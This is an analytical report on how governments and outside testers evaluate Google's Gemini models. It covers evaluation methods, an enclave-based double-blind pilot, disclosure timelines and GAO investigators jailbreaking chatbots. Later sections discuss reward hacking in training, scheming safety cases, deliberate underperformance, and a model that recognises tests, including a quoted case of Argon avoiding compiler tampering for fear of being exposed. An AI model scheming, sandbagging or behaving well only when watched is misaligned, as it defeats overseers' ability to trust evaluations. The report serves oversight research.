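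In biology and chemistry, UK AISI now relies less on multiple-choice questions, which a model can sometimes get right by elimination. It has more than 280 open-ended questions in each subject, on which human experts score 38 per cent in biology and 48 per cent in chemistry. For longer tasks, a model writes instructions for a laboratory procedure and an automated judge grades them from one to ten. A score below five means at least one essential part is missing. Researchers have tested selected instructions in a real laboratory to check whether the grades are valid.

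The institute also runs studies with human participants, as it said in 2024 it wanted to. In one experiment, non-experts tried to write a laboratory protocol for recovering a virus. Those with access to frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of producing a feasible protocol as those with only the internet. The confidence interval runs from 2.8 to 7.9, so the models helped, though it is uncertain by how much. This result is closer to what a government wants to know than a quiz score, because it measures what the model adds to a person's abilities. But such a study needs participants, supervision and time, so it is hard to fit into a short window before a release.

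UK AISI has released an engineering playbook for other institutes and private testers, and an international network it belongs to has completed its first guidance on good practice. UK AISI still runs each task ten times per model unless it states otherwise, and it still says that it may generally underestimate the upper limit of what models can do.

### What a short test can miss

A test long enough to measure a common ability can still be far too short to find a rare behaviour. If a model does something harmful with probability p on each run, the chance that the behaviour never appears in n independent runs is (1 − p)ⁿ, so the chance of seeing it at least once is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

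| How often the behaviour occurs | Chance of seeing it in 30 runs | Chance of seeing it in 300 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 run in 10 | 96% | almost 100% |
| 1 run in 100 | 26% | 95% |
| 1 run in 1,000 | 3% | 26% |
| 1 run in 10,000 | 0.3% | 3% |

Testers have usually seen no harmful case in n runs and want to know how common the behaviour could still be. The usual approach is to find the per-run probability p at which there would be only a 5 per cent chance of seeing no harmful cases, so they set (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05. Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

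After 30 runs with no harmful cases, the 95 per cent upper bound on the rate of harmful cases is about 10 per cent. After 300, it is about 1 per cent. If customers run the model a million times under similar conditions, a 1 per cent rate would produce 10,000 harmful cases.

In the o1 test, o1 failed one of UK AISI's easier hacking tasks in all ten attempts, while each of the two Claude models solved it once in ten. This does not show that o1 lacked a skill the others had, because a model that solves a task 10 per cent of the time will fail ten times in a row with probability 0.9¹⁰, or about 35 per cent. Ten failures are compatible with a true success rate as high as 26 per cent.

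These bounds are also too optimistic, because they assume that the test brings out the behaviour as often as real use would, and weak elicitation brings it out less often. If an attacker's methods trigger the behaviour five times as often as the testers' methods, 300 clean runs give a bound of 1 per cent under test conditions but 5 per cent for the attacker. Nobody knows the right multiplier in advance. It could have been large for the o1 testers, who had a single agent design and a model that had trouble using its tools. A model that recognises a test and behaves better during it would also make the bound too low.

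The bound applies only to the version of the model that was tested. Further training might make the behaviour rarer, for instance by teaching the model to refuse, or more common, for instance by making it better at using tools. A later version therefore has no bound until somebody tests it or shows that it behaves like the tested version.

The number of different tasks matters as well as the number of runs. Ten attempts at each of 30 tasks make 300 runs, but if none of the tasks includes the situation that triggers the behaviour, repeating them won't reveal it. The true bound may then be closer to the one for 30 runs. US AISI and UK AISI accounted for this in their scores by calculating margins of error across tasks rather than attempts.

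One confirmed success is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. A test that finds no such ability is weaker evidence, and its strength depends on the number of runs, their variety and the effort behind them. That evidence would be stronger if Google gave testers two more weeks or a version closer to the final one, which is why the terms missing from its agreements matter.

### Google's double-blind pilot

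Even private questions, such as the 600 in the American institute's chemistry test that FedScoop covered, may not stay private, because a tester who sends them through a programming interface also sends them to the developer. They could then end up in training data, perhaps by accident, and the next model might answer from memory. Trask and colleagues cite research that found strong evidence of leaked test questions in roughly half of 31 models. Developers can promise not to store the questions, but testers have to trust them to keep that promise.

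On 27 August 2026 Google DeepMind announced a trial of a technical answer. Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026), in *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, describe a test in which Google could not see the questions and the testers could not see the weights. Google ran it with four partners:

- The Singapore AI Safety Institute, a counterpart of the British and American bodies, supplied private prompts designed to draw out content that would be harmful in Singapore.
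- MLCommons, an organisation that develops AI benchmarks, supplied unpublished prompts from its AILuminate safety test.
- AVERI, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, ran the test with the MLCommons prompts. Fortune's *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits* (2026) covers its launch by Miles Brundage, who wants outside auditors to check AI companies.
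- OpenMined, a non-profit, provided PySyft, the software that coordinated the exchange.

The method depends on a secure enclave, an isolated environment inside a computer. RAND's *Confidential Computing, Secure Enclaves, and Attestation* explains that the hardware encrypts data before storing it in memory and decrypts it only when a computation needs it. The machine's owner therefore cannot read the data from its memory. Trask and colleagues describe how two parties who do not fully trust each other can use such an enclave.

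1. One party starts an enclave in a data centre and pays for it. That party can switch it off but has no other special control.
2. The chip produces a signed fingerprint of the software in the enclave. The signing key comes from secret numbers that the manufacturer burned into the chip, so the operator of the data centre cannot forge the signature.
3. Each party checks the fingerprint, a step known as attestation. If the software is public, anyone can rebuild it and confirm that it gives the same fingerprint.
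4. The developer uploads the weights and the tester uploads the questions, both over encrypted connections. The enclave runs code only after both sides have approved it.
5. The model answers the questions inside the enclave, the tester receives the overall scores, and the enclave shuts down. Its temporary encryption key disappears with it.

Each side may also want to keep some of its own code secret, but secret code could leak the other side's data. The designers therefore list permitted operations, such as adding numbers, that cannot send anything out of the enclave. Either side may hide the parts of its code that use only these operations.

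The pilot showed that two organisations could bring real secrets to such a test and keep them from each other, which had not happened before, according to OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model*. UK AISI and Anthropic had tried an earlier version in 2024, but they used GPT-2, an old public model, and five rows of a public dataset, so neither side risked exposing secrets. For the pilot, Google's security and legal staff had to agree to put commercial weights into a new system. Trask and colleagues put the computing overhead at under 5 per cent, so it should not be the main obstacle to wider use.

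The pilot is less impressive as a safety test because Google used a small, old model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Google's *Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite Model Card* (2025) dates from July 2025, 13 months before the announcement, and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite* describes a model two versions later in the same line. The pilot was therefore not pre-deployment testing, and its findings could not have affected the model's launch. It also did not show that the method works for Google's largest models, which need far more hardware than the single H100 chip used in the pilot. The model was a reasonable choice for a first attempt because a leak of its weights would have done limited damage, but this also means that Google risked little.

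The questions also had little to do with the dangers that worry governments most. MLCommons' *Benchmark for general-purpose AI chat model* measures how safely a chatbot responds in English to a naive or moderately knowledgeable user with malicious or vulnerable intent, not whether a model could break into a company's network. Isaac and colleagues suggest that the method will be especially useful for sensitive tests in cybersecurity and by government bodies. This is plausible, because an institute could use secret questions without showing them to a company. But neither the British nor the American institute took part, and nobody has yet shown that the method works with classified material.

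Long agent tasks would be harder to run this way. The o1 testers relied on reading failed attempts, fixing their set-up and trying again. Overall scores alone would not have shown them that the model was having trouble using its tools. An enclave could be set to return full records to the tester, but both sides would have to agree that those records revealed nothing about the model. Attestation also does not show whether the uploaded weights match the model that Google's customers use. The tester would have to take Google's word for that or compare the two models' answers.

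The test also requires some trust in the hardware. Trask and colleagues say that the protection holds unless the cloud provider and the chip manufacturer collude, or the manufacturer's secret keys leak. In the pilot, Google both owned the model and provided the cloud, so the testers' questions sat in the data centre of the company they were meant to be hidden from. The enclave is designed to allow this, but the chip makers were the only independent parties between Google and the test. Using an outside cloud company would have added another independent party.

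Census Labs, an outside security firm, has examined the same kind of Google Cloud machine. Its *Challenging the boundaries of confidential computing for AI* confirms that the basic isolation and attestation worked as intended. But the firm could not obtain the source code for some of the firmware that the fingerprint covers, so a tester can confirm that this firmware has not changed but cannot check what it does. Google could remove that doubt by publishing the code or by running the next test on another company's cloud.

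## What is known about outside tests of Gemini

Google DeepMind has said that UK AISI has tested its most capable models since 2023, but it did not list those models. Readers have to combine Google's model cards and safety reports with ministers' statements and press coverage to learn which Gemini models a government institute tested, when it received them and what it found. Google's reports on Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro, its main models of 2025, summarised outside testing without naming the testers. In October 2026, a British minister confirmed that UK AISI was testing Gemini 4 Argon.

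### The early models

In early 2024, Google was ahead of its rivals in giving UK AISI access, but its documentation was less complete. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* page has cards for Gemini 1.0, Gemini 1.5 and two smaller versions of Gemini 2.0, Flash and Flash-Lite, but none for Gemini 2.0 Pro. In a footnote, Google explains that it released 2.0 Pro "as an experimental model only". Google could therefore let people use a new model without publishing a card if it called the model experimental. It also called its next model experimental, and this time journalists objected.

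### Gemini 2.5 Pro reached the public before it reached UK AISI

The campaign group PauseAI set out the sequence of events in *Google’s violation of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments*. The group is not neutral, since it wants to halt the development of the most powerful AI systems, but it links the main dates to Google's own documents or to press reports.

- 25 March 2025: Google made Gemini 2.5 Pro Experimental available to anyone, free of charge. It published nothing about safety testing.
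- 3 April: Google's head of product for Gemini told the news site TechCrunch that the company had not published a card because it considered the release "experimental".
- 9 April: Fortune asked Google directly whether UK AISI had been involved in the testing. Google did not answer that question, but said that it had tested the model internally before release.
- 16 April: Google published a card for the model, which it now called a preview. The card did not mention outside testing.
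- 28 April: Google added a mention of "third party external testers" to the card, without naming them.
- April to June: Google published further technical reports. None of them named the testers or stated whether a government had been involved.

People could therefore use the model for 22 days before Google published a card, and for 34 days before it mentioned outside testers. When the card came out, Kevin Bankston, an expert on AI governance, pointed out to Fortune that it lacked important results, such as those of attempts to trick the model into giving instructions for bioweapons. He said Google might have released its most powerful model before it finished testing, or it might have finished and decided to hold back the results until all its users had the model.

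When British parliamentarians complained in an open letter that Google had broken its Seoul commitments, the company told Time magazine that it had shared the model with UK AISI only after releasing it on 25 March.

The clearest evidence on timing for any Gemini model concerns 2.5 Pro, which UK AISI tested after people had started using it. This counts against Google. PauseAI calls 2.5 Pro arguably the most capable model that any company had released by then, so it was the kind of model governments had hoped to see early. Google already had a working relationship with UK AISI, so the need to set one up can't explain the delay. Google's statement that the institute has tested its "most capable models" may still be true, since 2.5 Pro was eventually tested.

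Google's best defence is that the model was a trial version running on its own machines, so its staff could have restricted or withdrawn it at any time. But anyone who wanted to misuse it had the same access on 25 March as everyone else, whatever Google called it. A promise of testing "before deployment" means little if the company can release a model to the public without counting that as deployment.

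PauseAI also accuses Google of breaking two of the Seoul commitments. It says Google violated the spirit of the first, on assessing risks before deployment, and explicitly violated the eighth, on explaining how governments take part in assessments, "if at all". The second accusation is stronger, because the first commitment lets companies decide whether to use outside evaluations, while Google could have met the eighth with one sentence and did not provide it even when a reporter asked. The eighth commitment has no deadline, so Google could say that its later reply to Time met it, but that reply came too late to help anyone decide whether to trust the new model.

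### What Google's private testers did with 2.5 Pro

Google had outside testers examine Gemini 2.5 Pro in four areas: autonomous systems, cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction and risks to society. At least one tester had continuous access before deployment for more than three weeks and up to five. Google paid the testers for their time but let them choose their own methods. These details come from the Future of Life Institute's late-2025 comparison of AI companies, which drew on Google's answers to the institute's questions and on the model's technical report.

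The testers used the model through an API with the safety filters switched off, but the model still had its refusal training. Google gave none of its testers a "helpful-only" version, which has neither safeguard.

The Future of Life Institute lists the version they tested as "Preview 05-06", which suggests a date of 6 May 2025, six weeks after 2.5 Pro's first public release on 25 March. If the testers had their three to five weeks just before 6 May, they started in April, when the earlier version was already in wide use. The institute doesn't say which weeks, so some testers may have seen an earlier version before 25 March. But on the published evidence, "pre-deployment" may mean only that they had a later update before its release.

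Google's own staff then collected the testers' analyses and raw data, rated the severity of the harmful outputs, and wrote the reports. This has some advantages, because Google's staff know the company's thresholds and can compare results across testers. But readers get the company's version of what the outsiders found and have nobody to ask whether it is fair.

Google first released a short version of its model card. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (July 2025), the card had 17 pages, with eight on severe risks and half a page on outside evaluations. Outside testing of the finished Gemini app was no better documented. The AI Agent Index, a catalogue hosted at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, notes that Google mentioned "external raters" who attacked the app to find problems, but again did not name them.

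### Gemini 3 Pro: findings without names

Google described the outside tests of Gemini 3 Pro in more detail. It published the model's card on 18 November 2025, and its safety report from the same month summarises what outside testers found about weapons.

For chemical and biological weapons, outside testers acted out scenarios in which someone seeks the model's help. They found that it might save time for technically trained users. For people with less training, it was of minimal use and sometimes made things worse, because its answers lacked detail and added little to what was already available. For radiological and nuclear weapons, outside testers rated the model's potential for misuse as "moderate", the second-lowest of four grades. They judged its answers too incomplete and too hard to act on to help significantly.

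Google wrote that all these results were consistent with its own. Both sides did conclude that the model gave weapon makers little real help, but their reasons differed for nuclear weapons. Google's own experts found the model's nuclear answers generally accurate and actionable, but played down the danger because the answers contained little that was not on the web. The outside testers thought the answers were not actionable enough. The two groups may have asked different questions or used "actionable" differently. Readers cannot look up the testers' own report or write to them to find out, because Google referred to them only as "third party evaluator(s)", without saying who they were or how many.

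The outside testers evaluated "a similar earlier version" of Gemini 3 Pro. Google checked the final version with its own capability tests, found no material change and ran limited extra tests on weapons as a precaution. This procedure is reasonable, but the outside findings apply to the released model only if Google's comparison of the two versions was right.

Google's timing was better than it had been with 2.5 Pro, because it used the outside findings before release, when deciding whether the model had reached a critical capability level. Google also considered a laboratory trial by Panoplia Laboratories, which it did name. Researchers randomly assigned novices to use either AI models or only the internet while attempting tasks from a biological threat scenario. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Google helped to found, coordinated and partly funded the trial. The trial directly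 tested whether AI models help people in a real laboratory, but it included Gemini 2.5 Pro rather than its successor, and the results were preliminary.

Google DeepMind named Apollo Research and two other private organisations among the testers of Gemini 3 just over three weeks after the launch, when it announced its research memorandum with UK AISI. It did not say which findings came from which organisation. It could presumably have named them in the safety report too.

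A comment on the blog of Zvi, who reviews AI companies' safety reports, explains why naming the testers would be useful. Known testers could confirm the basic facts on the day of release and say they had found nothing alarming, even if their full reports took longer. This would burden Google very little. It would also give the testers some power, because people would notice if one declined to confirm Google's account.

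### Gemini 3.1 Pro and the Flash models of 2026

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro* (2026) describes the model as Google's most advanced for complex tasks as of February 2026. The model came out two months after the British government's memorandum and almost three months before the American agreement with CAISI. Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash, a faster and cheaper type of model, two weeks after the CAISI agreement. Neither the memorandum nor the American announcement commits Google to submit every model, so the dates alone do not show that an institute tested either model.

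After that, Google updated the Flash line about every three weeks. Its list of model cards gives 21 July for Gemini 3.6 Flash, 13 August for 3.7 Flash and 2 September for 3.8 Flash. Some outside testers of 2.5 Pro had up to five weeks. Testers who took that long on each Flash model would still have been working on one when the next came out.

According to the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google assesses a new frontier model for severe risks before its first release, and reassesses later versions if they have meaningful new capabilities or perform materially better. This saves testers from repeating work on models that barely differ. But Google's own staff take the measurements that trigger a reassessment, so they also influence when outsiders would have a reason to test again.

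Safeguards can also change between versions. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* reports that the company has recently strengthened its protections against severe risks and is still working on resistance to jailbreaks. An institute that had tested an earlier model's safeguards would have to test the new ones to know whether they worked better.

### A government institute tests an old model

In August 2026, Google named Singapore's AI Safety Institute among the testers in its double-blind pilot with the year-old Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. The pilot produced few public findings. MINT Research's digest *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance* (2026) reports that only the private tester AVERI could decrypt and grade the answers from its own run. AVERI then gave Google a confidential report with its impressions and a few numbers. Google and its partners published the method but no safety score for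 the model.

The pilot's finances were more transparent. AVERI's head, Miles Brundage, said publicly that it took no payment for the work. The organisation refuses cash from leading AI companies but accepts free use of their models, including Google DeepMind's. By contrast, Google paid the testers of 2.5 Pro, who were anonymous. Paid testers can still be honest, as auditors of company accounts show, but the public can better judge the risk of bias when it knows who they are.

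### Gemini 4 Argon

Google published a 14-page model card and a 217-page safety report for Argon. It explained that the growing abilities of frontier models call for "greater transparency and accountability to the public". The blogger Zvi welcomed the length but found the report frustrating because he often had no way to tell what a score meant. He also thought Google had chosen its comparisons with older models so that Argon always came out ahead.

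Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) covers independent testing in five sections: a general one, one on work with other third parties, and one each in the chapters on weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack and harmful manipulation. Each is about a page long. Together they give outside testing far more space than the half-page it had in the first model card for 2.5 Pro, but its share of the whole document has hardly grown.

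Outside testing was more valuable for Argon than for earlier models. For Gemini 3 Pro, testers had mostly confirmed that the model fell short of the critical levels. But Google could not rule out from its own tests that Argon, without its safeguards, was approaching those levels for cyberattack and biological weapons, two of the areas where governments have the most expertise.

Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, named UK AISI as a tester on 12 October 2026. The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* quotes him as saying that the institute's scientists "are now conducting rigorous evaluations" of the latest models, including Argon. He gave no results and did not say when the institute received the model. By then, Google had been offering Argon to selected cybersecurity specialists for 12 days.

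UK AISI may have had it for longer, since "now" can describe work already well under way. But access seems to have been in some doubt. In September, news media reported that the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US government had reviewed them. According to The Tribune's *Build machines that serve us*, Narayan said his government had worked with Washington and the companies for weeks to "retain access" to the most powerful models before release. LBC's *AI breach of UK cyber defences ‘likely, if not inevitable’, minister warns* went further and called the tests a reversal of a White House ban.

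The reports about the request mention OpenAI and Anthropic, not Google, so they do not show that Google held Argon back from UK AISI. But they suggest that a company's willingness to share a model may not be enough for UK AISI to get access. If the US government objected, Google would have to weigh its voluntary promise to Britain against the wishes of its home government.

Google mentioned only the US government's voluntary process and did not name a US institute. Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is Google’s most ambitious AI model yet* reported that testing with "US government agencies" had to finish before Argon's wider release. CAISI is the obvious candidate for this testing, given its May agreement with Google, but other agencies could have done some of it.

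Argon is the best example so far of Google's support for government testing. A minister has confirmed that UK AISI was working on it while Google still limited access, and Google described an American process before the wider release. With 2.5 Pro, UK AISI had to wait until after the public launch.

### How Google compares with its rivals

In late 2025, the Future of Life Institute compared how much four American developers disclosed about outside tests of a leading model. The time given is the longest any one tester had.

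| Company and model | Testers named | Government institutes named | Longest access | Deepest access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, GPT-5 | Nine | UK AISI and CAISI | Over 2 and up to 3 weeks | Helpful-only or base model |
| Anthropic, Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Two | UK AISI | Not stated | Early snapshots |
| Google DeepMind, Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | None | Over 3 and up to 5 weeks | Filters off, refusal training on |
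| xAI, Grok-4 | None | None | Over 5 weeks | Helpful-only or base model |

OpenAI disclosed the most. It listed what each tester examined (both government institutes, for example, looked at cyber, biological and chemical capabilities) and gave outside testers early versions and final launch candidates. Anthropic named fewer testers but said that UK AISI and Apollo Research had studied misalignment, including whether the model recognised tests. Anthropic had shared an early snapshot with UK AISI on 22 September 2025.

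Google did better than other developers on some points. Its testers could have more time than OpenAI's, and Google neither logged nor kept their questions, while OpenAI offered that protection on request and where technically feasible. Google also did more than Meta, DeepSeek and Alibaba, for which the Future of Life Institute found no mention of outside tests. Google's main weakness was that it did not name its testers, so readers could not tell from its documents whether a government had been involved.

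OpenAI and Anthropic also kept some control over what was published. Their testers could publish findings from before release only after the company had reviewed them, and OpenAI had the final say on what went into its safety report. But METR, one of OpenAI's named testers, published its full report on GPT-5, so readers could compare it with the company's summary. Google's testers were anonymous, and the public had no report from them to compare with Google's account.

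OpenAI also described its government tests outside its safety reports. In September 2025, it explained what a team from CAISI had worked on and why. The team had spent part of the summer looking for security vulnerabilities in ChatGPT Agent, a product that carries out tasks for the user.

Confidentiality does not require a company to hide a tester's identity, since OpenAI and Anthropic named the institutes that tested their unreleased models and continued to work with those institutes. Google might say that the institutes prefer discretion. UK AISI does keep some of its work secret, but it has no general rule against naming models. It published a joint assessment with CAISI of the cyber capabilities of Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and found that the model trailed the leading American ones. An institute may be freer to discuss a foreign model than one that a partner shared in confidence.

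Naming testers is limited evidence of safety. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026), written after OpenAI released that model in April, argues that government tests do little if the testers can't verify that a model is safe to release and the company has no duty to listen to them. This is a good reason not to rank the companies by disclosure alone, since OpenAI could name nine testers and ignore them all, and Google could listen carefully to testers it never named.

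Good disclosure does not guarantee access. Anthropic had named UK AISI as a tester in 2025, but when it released Mythos 5.1 in 2026, it said that no organisation outside the United States had the model. In October, the British government could name Google's Argon as a model that its institute was testing. On access alone, Google had caught up with or passed Anthropic, which used to disclose more.

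### Covert tests by the US Accountability Office

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, tested Gemini without arranging it with Google. In spring 2026 its investigators posed as ordinary users of the chatbots Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok. MeriTalk (2026) covered the resulting report, which GAO completed on 16 October and made public on 18 November.

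The investigators randomly assigned two of the chatbots to a scenario about a mass-casualty attack with an explosive device, and the other two to an attack on the electrical grid. All four resisted to some extent, for instance by refusing requests, and some of the investigators' accounts were suspended. But the investigators got past each chatbot's safeguards and obtained usable information in less than 12 hours of testing. They assembled plans from the answers, outside sources and their own experience, and judged the plans largely viable.

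Gemini was therefore among the products that gave usable help. GAO did not link its detailed findings to named products, so the public can't tell whether Gemini helped with the explosive or the grid, or how hard its safeguards were to bypass. GAO also withheld the prompts and methods. Google and the other companies replied in writing about their work to strengthen safeguards.

GAO agreed with Anthropic that the tests covered a single point in time, included too few trials for statistical significance and could not be used to compare products. The plans also drew on the investigators' own knowledge, so the tests do not show how much a chatbot adds to what a determined person could find elsewhere. Google examined that question for Gemini 3 Pro by comparing the model's answers with what was already on the web.

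The GAO test has an advantage over the cooperative ones because Google could not choose the testers, the version or the timing. GAO's investigators used the public product with all its protections on. But they could find the weakness only after the release, when anyone else could have found it too. UK AISI and CAISI can look for such weaknesses earlier if Google gives them the model in time.

The table sets these tests of Gemini side by side.

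| Model | Government tester named | Access before release? | What outsiders tested | Time | Findings, and who published them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, public from 25 March 2025 | UK AISI, in Google's later statement to Time | UK AISI: no. Private testers: possibly only before the May update | Private testers: autonomy, cyberattack, weapons, risks to society. UK AISI: not disclosed | Private testers: up to 5 weeks. UK AISI: not disclosed | Google's staff rated and summarised the private tests. UK AISI's findings: not disclosed |
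| Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | None in Google's summary | Yes, to a similar earlier version | Weapons of mass destruction, among other risks | Not given in Google's summary | Google: some time saved for trained users; "moderate" potential for radiological and nuclear misuse |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, July 2025 | Singapore's AI Safety Institute | No; tested about a year after release | Harmful content | July to August 2026 | Google and its partners published the method but no score |
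| Gemini 4 Argon, limited release from 30 September 2026 | UK AISI, named by a British minister | During the limited release; start date not given by the minister | Risks and safeguards, according to the minister | Not given by the minister | None in the minister's announcement |
| Gemini chatbot, spring 2026 | GAO | No; covert test of the public product | Help with an explosive device or a grid attack | Under 12 hours | GAO: usable information from all four chatbots, with details not attributed to named products |

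## Which of the company's feared risks the tests reach

Outside testers have examined Gemini mainly for the help it could give to people who build weapons or break into computers. Version 3.1 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also covers harmful manipulation, which it groups with weapons of mass destruction and cyberattack under misuse, and it deals with misalignment and the automation of AI research in a separate section. Government tests suit the misuse risks well and the other two much less, although hacking tests that went wrong produced some of the most useful evidence about misalignment in 2026.

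### Where the tests match Google's fears

For misuse, Google's staff try to estimate uplift, which is how much a model adds to what an attacker could do without it. The cyber and biological thresholds that Argon may have been approaching are both defined by uplift, as the summary quoted by Zvi shows.

UK AISI measures almost the same risks that concern Google. Its virus-protocol experiment measured uplift as the gap between people who had a model and people who had only the internet. Its simulated networks test whether a model can carry out an attack from start to finish, which is closer to Google's concern than questions about hacking would be. Google's Argon report also has a chapter on how well its safeguards cover dangerous requests and withstand jailbreaks, and UK AISI's staff regularly attack safeguards of this kind.

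Governments can also use classified knowledge to correct Google's assumptions, for instance about which steps are hard for weapon makers. Few private testers can do this, so it is the best reason for Google to involve a government.

Tests of a model without its safeguards are also relevant to how some customers will use it. Google plans to let trusted security experts use Argon without the cyber restrictions that apply to ordinary users, according to ynet's *גוגל חושפת מודל AI חדש, אבל לא ממהרת לשחרר אותו לציבור*. The reduced-safeguard model that an institute tests is close to the version those experts would use.

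The government tests match Google's concerns less closely on manipulation. Google used about 11 pages of the Argon report to assess the model against its manipulation level, compared with about five for weapons and two for cyberattack. But CAISI's mandate doesn't include manipulation among its examples of risks, and governments probably have less secret knowledge about persuasion than about nerve agents.

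A close match between the tests and the risks Google fears shows that the tests are useful, but it is weak evidence about Google's motives. Hacking and weapons of mass destruction threaten states, so both governments would ask to test for them even if Google had no concern about misuse, and they run similar tests on its rivals' models. Google's staff also still have to judge whether a model has reached one of the company's critical levels, because the institutes' scores don't settle that.

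### Misalignment can do harm before release

Most people get access to a Gemini model when Google releases it, so a test shortly before release can come in time to prevent most misuse. A misaligned model, however, could do harm without an outside user, wherever it runs with enough freedom. Because it first runs inside Google, it could do that harm before the test takes place.

One risk arises during training, when developers reward a model for completing tasks in practice environments. If a flaw in an environment lets the model cheat, training may reward the cheating and make it more common. Google therefore scans these environments for flaws and makes them harder to exploit. Outside testers who receive the finished model can look for cheating but cannot prevent the model from learning it.

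Thousands of Google employees were already using Argon for software development, research and writing when the company announced the model and limited outside access to selected specialists, ynet reported. The British minister confirmed UK AISI's tests 12 days after that announcement. Even if the institute had received Argon some weeks earlier, the model may already have been writing code inside Google. Argon was still largely undeployed where public misuse was the concern, but it was already in wide use inside the company, where misalignment could cause harm.

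Under the published terms, Google could run a new model internally for months before an institute saw it. NIST's announcement is about testing before public release, and the British memorandum does not mention internal use.

External reviewers found that Google's argument about internal deployment lacked basic details. In 2025 Google DeepMind researchers published a safety case arguing that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to cause severe harm by scheming, which means secretly pursuing goals its developers did not intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026) spent about four person-months reviewing it and reported in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind’s Scheming Inability Safety Case* that they could not tell which teams would use the model, for what purposes or under what oversight. It was also unclear to them whether "internal deployment" meant the laboratory alone or all of Google,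 which has some 185,000 employees and is responsible for products such as Android, Chrome and Search.

The reviewers also warn that a model could weaken Google's safety systems, either deliberately or because employees relied on it too much, without causing severe harm itself. A later model could then exploit the weakness. Tests of either model alone would miss the problem because it lies in the company's systems.

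### An argument that is becoming harder to make

The safety case had two steps. The first was that a scheming model would need both situational awareness (knowledge of what it is and how people use and watch it) and the ability to act covertly as well as the most skilled humans. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. If both hold, the developer does not have to show that the model has good intentions, which would be much harder.

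Barrett and colleagues praise Google for publishing the argument and its tests, but they dispute the argument's first step. A faulty update by the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers in July 2024. In 2012, a bad software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused 45 minutes of erroneous orders and lost the firm more than $460 million. In both cases, a system only had to be able to make one important change that ordinary checks failed to stop, and it didn't need stealth to do so.

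These examples show that a single change can do great damage, but both were accidents. Someone planning such damage would usually have to hide the intention beforehand, so a scheming model would usually still need stealth. The examples show that it would need less if the company's ordinary checks were weaker, and an outsider cannot judge those checks by testing the model alone.

Google's findings on Argon make the second step more doubtful. The company could not rule out that Argon, without extra protections, was approaching the tracked level for stealth and situational awareness. This level concerns evading basic oversight and is below the ability of the most skilled humans, so the 2025 argument might still hold for Argon, but with a smaller margin for error. Barrett and colleagues expect the margin to keep shrinking, because situational awareness and some of the skills behind stealth also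 make a product more useful. Google therefore has a commercial reason to improve them.

Google now relies more on monitoring its models. According to Zvi, it has built a platform that monitors agents' reasoning and actions and alerts a dedicated response team. Google also assessed how far AI was automating the company's research, and concludes in the Argon report that AI is automating some components, but that humans remain involved and the process as a whole has not accelerated significantly. These conclusions depend on how Google's employees work, what permissions they give to agents and whether the response team reacts in time. An institute that received only a model could not check any of this.

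### A model that recognises the test

Evaluation awareness makes misalignment harder to test at any stage. Zvi reports that Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models, and that the evidence is mixed on how much this changes its behaviour. In one example he quotes, Argon decided against tampering with a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The model's reason was "I will become a famous example of a deceptive AI in a research paper". It made the right decision, but it might decide differently if it thought no researcher was watching.

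The rule of three can be used to estimate how much a model's ability to recognise tests weakens their results. After n runs without misbehaviour, the rule puts the upper bound on the rate of misbehaviour at about 3/n. Suppose a model would misbehave with probability p in a run that it takes for real use, but recognises a share r of tests and always behaves well in those. Testers then see misbehaviour at a rate of only (1 − r)p, so the upper bound on p is about 3 / [n(1 − r)]. For 300 clean runs, the bound changes with r as follows.

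| Share of tests the model recognises | Upper bound on misbehaviour in real use |
|---|---|
| None | 1% |
| 50% | 2% |
| 90% | 10% |
| 99% | 100%, so the test gives no assurance |

This calculation is pessimistic, since a model may recognise a test and behave no differently. But the testers don't know r. They can count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but it may suspect one without writing so. Running more tests of the same kind lowers the bound slowly. At 99 per cent recognition, testers would need 30,000 clean runs to get back to a bound of 1 per cent. Making the tests harder to distinguish from real work would help more, and Google has the records of real work needed to do this.

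Misuse tests have the same weakness, because a model that recognised the questions as a test could deliberately give poor answers about weapons. Google covers evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in the weapons chapter of the Argon report. An institute's private questions may be less familiar to the model, but those about nerve agents can still look like a test.

### Whether outsiders checked Google's findings

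It is unclear whether anyone outside Google tested Argon for misalignment before release. The Argon report has a separate subsection on independent testing under weapons, cyberattack and manipulation, but not under the threshold assessments, the review of AI research or the wider assessment of loss of control. This suggests that outside testers concentrated on misuse, but does not prove it, because Google also describes independent testing in a general section that may cover more than misuse. Google had worked with suitable testers before, including Apollo Research.

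Google's treatment of misalignment has changed quickly. In November 2025, Google still described its approach as "exploratory", though it had established risk domains for weapons, cyberattack, manipulation and AI research. By October 2026 it was publishing at least 30 pages on loss of control. That is serious work, and a company that only wanted to look responsible could have stopped at weapons and hacking. But readers have to rely mostly on Google's own account of loss of control, the area where an outside opinion would be hardest to replace.

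Of the two institutes, UK AISI is the better placed to give one, because loss of control is part of its remit.

### UK AISI finds deception in a hacking test

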